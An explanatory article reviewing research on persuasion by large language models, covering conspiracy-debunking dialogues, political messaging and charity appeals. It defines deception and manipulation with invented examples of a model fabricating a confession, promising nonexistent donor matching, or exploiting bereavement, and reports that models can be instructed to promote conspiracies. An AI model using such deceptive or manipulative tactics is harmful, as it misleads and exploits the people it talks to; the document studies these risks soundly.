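# Persuasion by large language models: conspiracy beliefs, charitable giving, deception and harm

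## What does it mean for a language model to persuade someone?

Persuasion by large language models is the use of machine-written text to change what people believe, want or do. A large language model is a program that developers train on a vast amount of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. Further training turns it into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers have used these models to argue for government policies, to raise money for charities and, in a well-known 2024 experiment, to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Most of the researchers' methods come from survey experiments in political science and psychology.

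A model takes a side when someone instructs it to in a prompt, which is written in ordinary language. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for about 200 words that would persuade a reader that "we should enforce a total smoking ban in public places." Replacing that claim with its opposite makes the model argue the opposite case. In a conversation, the prompt applies to every reply. The simplest prompt that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gave the model a stance and told it to be as persuasive as it could. Other prompts added a method, such as telling stories or presenting many facts.

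### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, includes both fair and unfair means. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. The invented examples below come from fundraising and from debunking, which means using evidence to argue that a conspiracy theory is false. A conspiracy theory explains major events by secret plots, according to the definition quoted in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026).

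| | Debunking the belief that the Moon landings were staged | Raising money for a children's charity |
|---|---|---|
| Fair persuasion | The model explains that observatories still bounce lasers off reflectors that Apollo crews left on the Moon. | The model gives the true price of a vaccine dose and works out how many doses £10 buys. |
| Deception | The model invents a confession by a leading promoter of the hoax theory. | The model promises that a sponsor will double each gift, although no sponsor exists. |
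| Manipulation | The model suggests that the person's children must be ashamed of such a parent. | The model learns of a recent bereavement and hints that refusing would dishonour the dead. |

A model can deceive someone without saying anything false. For example, it could truthfully write that every pound from last month's appeal reached children, but leave out that the appeal raised only £40. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) ties deception to the intention to create a false belief, whether or not the words are false. By this test, an honest mistake is not deception, even if it does a lot of damage.

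The most widely used scheme for classifying persuasion by AI comes from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They distinguish rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. They count deception as a form of manipulation, but note that manipulation can also play on someone's emotions without creating a false belief. They acknowledge that the two categories are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

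*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason misses some manipulation and includes some innocent influence. For instance, people accept much of what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, but ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adds that terms such as "belief" and "intent" are awkward to apply to AI systems. This matters less in an experiment, because a person wrote the prompt and the purpose can be read in it.

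Whether the means were fair is also a separate question from whether the result was good. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm, the wrong of undermining someone's reasoning even if the persuasion fails, from outcome harm, a change of belief or behaviour against the person's interest. Sound reasons can also lead to a bad outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy.

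### The standard experiment

Persuasion experiments usually measure how much people's views or behavior change, and they work in much the same way whether the methods of persuasion are fair or unfair. The political experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, are a good example.

A participant first rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. One step on this scale is called a percentage point, or a point. Researchers often average the answers to several similar questions because a single answer is noisy. Hackenburg and colleagues used three questions, and Bai and colleagues used five.

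A computer then assigns each participant at random to persuasion or to a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in age, politics, stubbornness and every other trait, including unmeasured ones. Any later gap beyond what chance would produce must come from a difference in what the groups did. Control participants usually do something similar without the persuasion. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control participants chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political subject. Some of Bai and colleagues' control participants read about the history of skiing.

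The persuasion comes next. In the 2025 political experiments, the conversations ran from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone then answers the original questions again. Some teams repeat the questions weeks or months later to see how much of the change remains.

Asking participants the same question twice can make results much more precise, but it could also bias them if people cling to their first answer. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, describe influential earlier work that found the gain in precision without the bias. They partially replicated it by rerunning six classic political science experiments with 13,163 participants, and concluded that asking twice is better for most survey experiments. Many teams also preregister their studies by publishing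 their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to search the results afterwards for whatever looks impressive.

### Points and per cent

Suppose, in an invented experiment, that people who believe a conspiracy theory rate their belief at 80 on average before it starts.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the model | 80 | 64 | −16 points |
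| Control group | 80 | 79 | −1 point |

The control group fell by one point without any persuasion, so the model can take credit only for the rest:

(64 − 80) − (79 − 80) = −16 + 1 = −15 points.

The effect is a 15-point reduction. The 16-point fall in the model's group, from 80 to 64, could also be reported as a 20% reduction in belief. Both figures are correct, but the 20% is relative to the starting level and includes the one-point drift that the control group shared. Had the group started at 40, the same 16-point fall would have been a 40% reduction. The 20% figure also doesn't mean that one person in five gave up the theory, since everyone might have moved a little, or a few people a long way. At 64, the average participant still leans towards belief.

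A gain in persuasion can look much larger as a percentage than as points on a hundred-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a static message, one fixed persuasive text that people read, with a dialogue, in which the model answers what the person writes. With GPT-4o, dialogue was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than the static message. With GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.60 points, or 52%.

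However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute such contrary findings to smaller studies. Their own sample was large enough to detect a difference of this size reliably, so their result deserves more weight, at least for the models and British political issues they tested.

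An effect size also depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that favoured one side, so they tested whether a conversation persuades people more than slanted reading does. Their results are not directly comparable with those from studies that use a neutral control, which test whether the conversation has any effect.

### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

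A rating records an attitude. An intention is what someone says they will do, and behaviour is what they then do. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) states that purely hypothetical intentions may not reliably predict action, and that outcomes requiring participants to give something up are preferable.

Akbulut and colleagues measured all three in 10,101 people across the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the policy experiments, participants rated a policy, said whether they would sign a petition about it, and then chose whether to give part of a bonus to a campaigning organisation, which they learned at the end was fictitious. Talking to the model made people more willing to sign than reading the cards did, but produced no detectable difference in giving. The pattern reversed in the finance experiments, where people put more money behind their investment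 choice but were not detectably more willing to consult an adviser. In the health experiments, the groups differed in their beliefs but not in either kind of commitment.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, counted only people who completed a real petition with their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, or roughly 13 and 20 more signatures per hundred participants. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the size of the attitude shift had almost no correlation with the increase in signatures (0.05). A second study with eight persuasion strategies also found no significant correlation. A large shift on a 0–100 attitude scale is therefore weak evidence about what people will do.

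### Two standing doubts

Participants who rate a belief, spend ten minutes with a chatbot that argues against it, and then rate the belief again can guess what the researchers hope to see. If they give the answer they think the researchers want, the result is an experimenter demand effect. A neutral control group does not remove this effect, because its participants chat about an unrelated subject and get no hint of the answer the researchers want.

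Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested for the problem in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* by repeating five political science designs with more than 12,000 participants and telling some of them what the researchers expected. This information did not change the effects. Even offering money for answers that matched the expectation did not consistently shift responses. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson likewise conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

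A blog post, *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), suggests a less reassuring explanation for this result, which is that participants fail to please researchers only because they are barely paying attention. If so, the result may not hold in a long conversation, where people have to read and reply. Better evidence comes from outcomes that are hard to fake, such as signing real petitions, and from effects that last. Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect a small part of the models' effect on attitudes five to ten months later, and they argue that politeness or inattention alone would be unlikely to last that long. Demand may still inflate the immediate ratings somewhat, but it is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

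The other doubt is whether the participants represent the public. Most are members of online panels who signed up to answer surveys for money, and researchers then exclude some of them. In their smoking-ban experiment, Bai and colleagues began with 2,096 responses and analysed 1,203, having excluded, among others, people who failed an attention check and people who already supported the ban almost completely. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within the remaining sample, but it does not make that sample representative of the public.

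Matching a panel to the population on age, sex and ethnicity makes it more representative, but it still leaves out people who would never agree to the conversation, and they may be the hardest to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of 49 subgroups, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on one type of volunteer. Country seems to matter more, since outcomes in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States.

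Payment also helps secure participants' attention. In the 2025 political experiments, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held some interest. Even so, the researchers doubt that many people would sustain a demanding political discussion with a chatbot outside a survey. Experimental effects are best read as effects on people who are already listening.

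### Early experiments

The donation research began with conversations between people. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked one to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. Across 1,017 dialogues, 54% of the people being persuaded donated. The study had no unpersuaded control group, so it is unclear how many would have donated anyway. In the 300 dialogues that the team analysed closely, 88 people agreed to donate but gave nothing. To help build an automated persuader, the researchers also labelled ten persuasion strategies, including emotional appeals and opening with a small request. *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue* (2022) describes a chatbot that drew on these dialogues, and Labruna,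 Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) still use them as test data in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*.

Bai and colleagues ran an early controlled test of political messages written by language models. Their three preregistered experiments, conducted in November and December 2022 and published in 2025, used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and included 4,829 Americans. Reading one short model-written message raised support for a smoking ban by 3.62 points, for an assault weapons ban by 1.81 points, and for a mixed set of four other policies by 3.15 points. Messages by ordinary people, who were offered a $100 prize for the most persuasive text, did about as well on the two topics where the researchers compared them, raising support for the smoking ban by 3.36 points and for the assault weapons ban by 2.35 points. About 94% of those who read a model's message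 on assault weapons thought a human had written it.

Later models have surpassed these results. In the experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues began in October 2025, ordinary people writing in live text chats moved attitudes by 4.7 points, and the AI systems moved them 8.2 points more than that.

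## Can a chatbot talk people out of a conspiracy theory?

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, September 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that standard rebuttals of conspiracy theories fail because they miss many of the points that convinced a particular reader. Committed believers tend to know a lot about their theory, and two people who share it may rely on quite different evidence. A language model can answer whatever each person brings up. Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs differently, by the needs they satisfy, such as a wish for control, for certainty or to feel unusual. If people believe a theory because they want to, evidence against it should do little to change their minds.

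### The 2024 experiments

The researchers recruited American adults through an online panel, with quotas that matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one sentence stating the participant's "focal belief", which would be the subject of the conversation. The participant rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers excluded people who named no genuine conspiracy theory, who rated theirs below 50, or who said that the model had summarised it wrongly. In the first study, 72% of those who finished the opening questions remained.

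A computer then assigned 60% of the participants at random to a debunking conversation. The model received the person's theory, reasons and rating, with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was unsupported. The other 40% chatted with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, so people in the debunking group still read many arguments against their own reasons. Afterwards, participants rated the same sentence again.

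In the first study, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat did. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 13.8 to 19.7 points. Belief fell by 21% from its starting level in the debunking group and by 1% in the control group.

In the first study, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming one of their own, so the list might have suggested theories to them. For the second study, the researchers dropped the list and asked more neutrally about theories involving secret plans. They also disabled pasting to make it harder for participants to have another chatbot write their answers. The difference between the groups was 12.3 points. In relative terms, belief fell by 19% in the debunking group and 3% in the control group. The falls of 21% in the first study and 19% in the second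 are the source of the "20%" in most accounts of the research. A smaller supplementary study used Lucid, a survey supplier whose respondents are less attentive, and still found a difference of 11 points.

The researchers sorted the theories into 12 common types and found that the effect did not vary reliably between them. Belief fell by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19.

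### A conversation with the bot

The team also released a public version of the chatbot, called DebunkBot. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) describes trying it with the theory that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. As his reason, he cited how close the city's virology institute was to the first outbreak. The bot first welcomed his openness and agreed that it was natural to question such a coincidence. When he brought up trust in large organisations and bias among scientists, it called these important points, then argued at length.

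Dollman found the bot's replies friendly, like customer service, and rather evasive. About three quarters of the way through the conversation, he asked for the single piece of evidence most damaging to the laboratory theory. The answer was the most convincing thing the bot had written so far. He concluded that the bot was too reactive, because it answered each of the believer's points in turn and never led with its own best evidence.

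Some participants in the *Science* experiments were more impressed. One who discussed the Illuminati called the conversation "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense."

The chatbot's friendly tone probably matters less than its evidence. The NZ Herald reported Rand's account of a follow-up experiment in which a version of the chatbot told to correct people "without the niceties" worked just as well. *Just the facts* tested eight variants of the conversation in a further experiment with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes.

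### Did the change last, and did it spread?

The researchers contacted the first study's participants again ten days and two months after the conversation. Both times, average belief in the focal theory was not detectably different from its level at the end of the conversation.

About 16% of participants had dropped out by ten days and about 32% by two months. If people whose belief had rebounded were more likely to drop out, the effect would look more durable than it was. Costello and colleagues therefore recalculated it as if everyone missing had returned to their original rating, and still found a reduction of 12.7 points. But they put the missing share at 14%, which is much closer to the ten-day dropout than to the two-month one, so the two-month result depends more on the people who came back. Somewhat reassuringly, the treated participants who left had started with about the same level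 of belief as those who stayed.

Belief also fell in theories that the conversation had not covered. Across the 15 well-known theories, leaving out any that matched the person's focal belief, average ratings fell by 3.1 points after debunking and rose by 1.6 points after the control chat. Most people already doubt most of the theories on such a list, so their ratings have little room to fall. The effect is clearer in ratings that started above 50, which fell by 9.4 points after debunking and by 3.3 points after the control chat.

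The control group's fall is probably regression to the mean. When researchers select ratings because they are high, some are high by chance, and those tend to fall when people are asked again. Subtracting the control group's fall leaves about 6 points of spillover. After two months, the difference was still 5.3 points.

In the second study, the researchers asked what people intended to do. After debunking, participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were also slightly less inclined to join a protest supporting the theory, but this difference could easily have been due to chance, and few had wanted to protest in the first place.

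The researchers also tried to measure actual behaviour. They had GPT-4 Turbo write each participant a petition meant to oppose their theory, and the survey asked whether they would sign it. Crowd workers judged that only 199 of the 404 petitions opposed the theory. For example, the model offered a participant who believed the government was hiding aliens a petition for greater government transparency about aliens. The researchers discarded the measure, so their only evidence on behaviour is what participants said they intended to do.

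### Committed believers

Participants in the second study rated, from 0 to 8, how important the theory was to their understanding of the world. The conversation reduced belief less among people who gave higher ratings. Among those who gave the highest rating, the reduction was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. The model probably had some effect on this group, but the effect may have been very small.

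Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who believed nearly all of the 15 listed theories. The effect was larger among participants who trusted AI and public institutions more. Costello and colleagues used a statistical method to search for subgroups that responded differently, and it predicted a reduction in every subgroup, ranging from 6.6 to 20.5 points.

These findings don't cover the most devoted believers, and the researchers acknowledge that people active in conspiracy groups might respond differently. In a commentary published with the article in *Science*, Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon doubted that people with little trust in scientific institutions would talk to the bot, NZ Herald reported. Trust also predicted the size of the effect, so the people least willing to talk to the bot are probably also among the hardest to persuade.

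### Were the model's claims true?

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 claims from example conversations covering the 11 main kinds of theory. The checker rated 127 of them true (99.2%), one misleading and none false, and found no political bias in any. This is a good result, but the sample was small and came from only a handful of conversations, so the true error rate could be several times higher than 0.8%. The check also provides little evidence about misleading omissions.

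The model did not appear to reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. About 1.2% of participants named one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but the confidence interval, from −39 to 52, is too wide to show much about the size of the change. The difference between their change in belief and that of the other participants was statistically significant, which is mildly encouraging.

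Dollman had a less encouraging experience on the public site, in a separate section for beliefs that experts dispute. He suggested that the benefits of ketogenic diets might go beyond eating fewer calories, and put his confidence at 55%. The model, which had instructions to reduce belief regardless of the claim's merits, argued against him as though he had been certain of something absurd. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that a model with the opposite instructions can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

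### The expression of concern

In June 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the journal examines it, without retracting it. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the article's authors had learned of inconsistencies that made some of the published values hard to reproduce. They then found that their analysis code had not applied the same screening criteria as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

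A careful reader could have noticed that the article's abstract gives 2,190 participants, while its methods section lists 774 in the first study and 1,553 in the second, a total of 2,327.

The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis, redone from the raw data. Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change. In September 2026 the authors added corrected data to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Correct screening leaves 748 participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses include the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who gave complete ratings before and after the conversation, about 7% fewer than the original 2,190. The archive still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect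 lasted two months.

The effect sizes above are those *Science* printed in 2024. The authors report that the corrected results match them in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. That is plausible, because people were screened on answers they gave before the conversation. A looser or stricter screen should therefore affect the debunking and control groups about equally, and is unlikely to create a gap of 12 to 17 points where none existed. The effect of the spliced rows is harder to judge from a description. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that *Science* had published a correction or lifted the notice.

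Evidence from other teams would resolve more questions than the correction can. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers have his word that the finding holds up but don't yet know how large the effect was.

Dollman subtitles his analysis a replication, but it Uses answers from visitors to the DebunkBot website who agreed to share them with researchers, rather than the *Science* data. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% had not changed and 17% were more certain (the total is 101% because of rounding). The site had no control group, and its visitors were unusual: 68% leaned Democratic, most had a university degree, and some were evidently trolling. The figures are most useful as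 a reminder that people's responses vary and that some people become more convinced.

### Antisemitic theories and election denial

Conspiracy theories about Jews are a harder test, because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice and identity. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, January 2025) tested the method on 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. The team includes all three researchers who wrote the *Science* article, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the report.

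This experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. One control group discussed working from home. Another read a short statement calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any counterargument. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat and by 9.3 points more than the statement.

The comparison with the warning also gives a rough idea of how large the experimenter demand effect, or pressure to agree with the researchers, could be. People who read the warning knew what the researchers thought of their belief, but they moved only about 4 points more than people who had talked about working from home. Pressure to agree could therefore explain perhaps 4 of the 13 points. Most of the effect seems to come from the arguments, although a long conversation might put more pressure on people than a short statement does.

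The participants' reasons also varied as much as was assumed in the 2024 article. Of the claims people made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% came from only one participant each, so a fixed leaflet could not have answered them all.

Rabb and colleagues also measured how favourably people viewed Jews. On average, the conversation made no detectable difference, but among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points compared with the unrelated chat. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, but it included far fewer people. The reduction in conspiracy belief was weaker among the most antisemitic participants.

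About five weeks later, 896 people returned. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight after it, and was now 70.3, so 80% of the fall remained. The researchers' main estimate is lower, at 49%, because belief in the control group had also drifted down, narrowing the gap between the groups. The effect lasted less well than in the *Science* study, where it barely faded over two months. In a separate check, the groups still differed significantly in conspiracy belief at the follow-up, but not in attitudes towards Jews.

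Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested the method on election denial, a belief with a strong partisan pull. They ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The experiments took place before the 2024 presidential election, while the subject was still a current political issue. The model fact-checked the participant's own claim in both versions of the debunking conversation. One version tailored the information to the person, and the other tailored its appeal to the person's values.

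Both versions reduced confidence in the claim, compared with an unrelated conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was wrong. They worked about equally well, so appealing to values was not detectably better than presenting relevant information.

The strongest election deniers moved the most, while the *Science* study found a weaker effect among committed believers. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Someone can be sure that an election was stolen without building a worldview around it. A person who starts near the top of a scale also has more room to move down.

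### Theories that are still forming

In their commentary, Bago and Bonnefon also wondered how a model would handle new conspiracy theories. A model can draw on decades of published work about the Moon landings, but in the days after a shooting there may be hardly any facts available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments after two such events.

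A gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024. Within a week, half of a representative American sample had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it. Researchers ran their first experiment 3 to 11 days after the shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, with 472 people who held conspiratorial views of the event. In September 2025 another gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and 6 to 8 days later the researchers ran a preregistered version with 1,042 people who held such views of that killing.

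Half of the participants talked to a Google model instructed to argue them out of their theory (Gemini Pro 1.5 in the first experiment and Gemini Pro 2.5 in the second). A quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. The remaining quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, with citations from news organisations. Comparing the first group with the last shows whether the conversation adds anything to accurate information on its own.

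The conversation lowered belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points more than the unrelated debate did in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact list did, respectively. When little was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution, asking questions and pointing to credible sources.

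The table compares the experiments that reported effects in points. The first two rows combine the corrected participant counts with the effects published in 2024.

| Theories discussed | Model | Believers | Fall compared with unrelated chat | Fall compared with a warning or fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any theory, first 2024 study | GPT-4 Turbo | 748 | 16.8 points | Not tested |
| Any theory, second 2024 study | GPT-4 Turbo | 1,346 | 12.3 points | Not tested |
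| Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,224 | 13.1 points | 9.3 points (warning) |
| Attempt on Trump | Gemini Pro 1.5 | 472 | 7.0 points | 5.6 points (fact list) |
| Killing of Kirk | Gemini Pro 2.5 | 1,042 | 7.5 points | 6.5 points (fact list) |

The effect on new theories was roughly half as large as the effect on established ones. A shortage of facts may be the reason, but the comparison cannot show this because the experiments also used different models and participants. The researchers suggest that the shortage may hinder new believers as well as the chatbot, since the believers have had little time to collect evidence of their own.

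Gemini also got a recent event wrong. In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, it told participants that he had not been murdered. Seven of those participants were among the 1,042 believers, and the researchers kept them in the analysis.

More people also quit the debunking conversation than the other tasks. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left it early, compared with 3 in the unrelated debate and none reading the fact list. Costello, Rabb and colleagues counted everyone who left as unchanged, which makes their estimates conservative. Under a harsher assumption about who had left, the debunking conversation's advantage over the fact list in the Trump experiment was no longer certain, but all the main results of the Kirk experiment held.

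A conversation about one shooting may make people a little more sceptical of conspiracy theories about the next, but the evidence for this is much weaker than for the immediate effect. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, a second gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and 270 of the original believers answered a survey about it. Those who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked 872 returning believers about an attack on a church in Michigan and found no difference between the groups. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and lost statistical significance after adjusting for who had returned.

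### What a 20% fall means for one person

On the scale from the 2024 experiments, 75 means "probably true" and 50 means "uncertain". A 20% fall from 80 to 64 therefore moves a person from just above "probably true" to about halfway between "probably true" and "uncertain". If the ratings were probabilities, the person's doubt would have nearly doubled, from 20% to 36%.

Few people use the scale that precisely. Dollman found that answers on the public site clustered at 0, 50 and 100, and that the most common pattern was 100 both before and after the conversation.

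In the first 2024 study, after the debunking conversation, 27.4% of participants rated their theory below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Among 100 believers, the conversation would therefore move about 25 more people below the midpoint than would have moved without it. Some of them would reject the theory, and others would slip only from, say, 55 to 45. About 73 of the 100 would stay at or above 50. Most of those would still lean towards the theory, many with less confidence than before.

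## Can text written by a model raise charitable giving?

Giving to charity costs participants money, unlike changing a rating on a survey, so donations are a harder test of persuasion than stated beliefs.

In some experiments on charitable giving, people divide a fixed sum between charities, so persuasion can only redirect the gift. In others, people can keep the money, so persuasion can lead them to give more.

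Suppose someone moves 20p of a £1 gift from a donkey sanctuary to a malaria charity. The malaria charity gains 20p, the sanctuary loses 20p, and the donor is no poorer. The change does good only if the malaria charity can do more with the 20p than the sanctuary could. If the donor instead gives the malaria charity an extra 20p of their own money, the sanctuary loses nothing.

### Redirecting a gift

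Donors often support charities that do less good per dollar than others. A common explanation is that people give out of feeling, so evidence about results does not move them. In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could change donors' choices. Thomas Costello and David Rand worked on both this study and the conspiracy experiments.

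Each participant split $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation pays for mosquito nets, and evaluators rate it among the world's most effective charities. Some participants then had a conversation with a model that argued for the foundation. Others read a static message, written by a model, that made the same case, and a control group had a conversation without the persuasion. Everyone then split the dollar again.

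*Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, a later account of the experiment covering 1,949 Americans, reports that the dialogue raised donations to the foundation by 45.9% and the static message raised them by 28.7%, compared with the control group. The 2025 account, which had 1,952 participants, reports increases of 46.6% for the dialogue and 28.7% for the static message.

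Both summaries give the effects as percentages without the average number of cents donated, so their practical size is hard to judge. If the control group gave the foundation 20 cents of each dollar, the dialogue added about 9 cents and the static message about 6; if it gave 40 cents, they added about 18 and 11. Whatever the control group gave, people who had the dialogue gave the foundation about 13% more than people who read the static message (1.459 ÷ 1.287 ≈ 1.13).

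The static message had over 60% of the dialogue's effect. Many charities may still find it more useful, because they can put it in a leaflet or an email, while a dialogue needs a donor who is willing to write back.

The dialogue also shifted participants' moral attitudes about charitable giving, so some may have changed their minds about how people ought to give as well as where to send one dollar.

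Participants could not keep any of the dollar, so following the model's advice cost them nothing and only reduced what their favourite charity received. The experiment shows that a model can influence which charity people choose, but it does not test whether a model can persuade them to give more.

A model can also steer money away from cost-effective giving. In a study of petitions by Hackenburg and colleagues, British participants raised money for a campaigning organisation by clicking on a screen, and at the end could switch it to GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar. People who had talked to a persuasive model about the organisation's petition were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the organisation. In a second study, participants decided where to send 25p, and the conversation made them 6.1 points more likely to choose the organisation.

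The models in that study argued for a petition and were not told to compare charities, but their conversations still affected where the money went. Whether persuasion makes giving more effective depends on the cause the persuader chooses.

### Do models write better appeals than people?

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, compared short appeals by human writers and GPT-4.5 in two preregistered experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six posts for six real cancer research charities, laid out like posts on X (formerly Twitter). Human writers wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three, but the posts weren't labeled. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities as they liked.

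In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students with training in behavioural science. They had the same instructions and 280-character limit as the model. In the second experiment, the researchers gave the human side more help. They recruited 164 ordinary Americans from the same online panel as the participants, asked them to write the personalised posts for people like themselves, and promised $10 to the writers of the ten most effective appeals. The model's posts were the same as in the first experiment.

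| Average donation per post | Human posts | Model posts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.27 cents | 1.42 cents | 0.15 cents |
| Second experiment | 1.05 cents | 1.33 cents | 0.28 cents |

The model's posts raised about 12% more than the human posts in the first experiment and 27% more in the second. In both cases the difference was a fraction of a cent. Caffier and colleagues suggest that the gap widened because ordinary people write less skilfully than trained students, even when offered a prize. Neither group of writers was made up of professional fundraisers.

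The experiments also do not show that a charity would raise more in total by switching to a model. Participants paid for all six donations from the same 10 cents, so an extra cent for one charity could come from the participant's pocket or from another charity. Every participant saw both human and model posts. Among donors, the model's posts received 52.7% of the money given away in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second. This is evidence that better-written appeals attract a larger share of a small budget, but it is little evidence about whether they lead people to give more overall.

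The team also varied how well the appeals fitted their readers. Generic posts addressed everyone, personalised posts matched the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and falsely personalised posts addressed someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones, but falsely personalised posts raised less. In the second, personalised posts raised more, with an average of 1.37 cents compared with 1.11 cents for generic posts and 1.10 cents for falsely personalised ones.

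False personalisation had a clearer negative effect on readers' opinions of the model's posts. In the second experiment, readers rated the persuasiveness of the model's generic posts at 4.94 on a seven-point scale and its falsely personalised posts at 4.55. False personalisation made no detectable difference to the ratings of human posts. The model may have written more obviously for its intended reader, which would make a mismatch easier to notice. A charity with out-of-date records would therefore have reason to prefer the model's generic posts.

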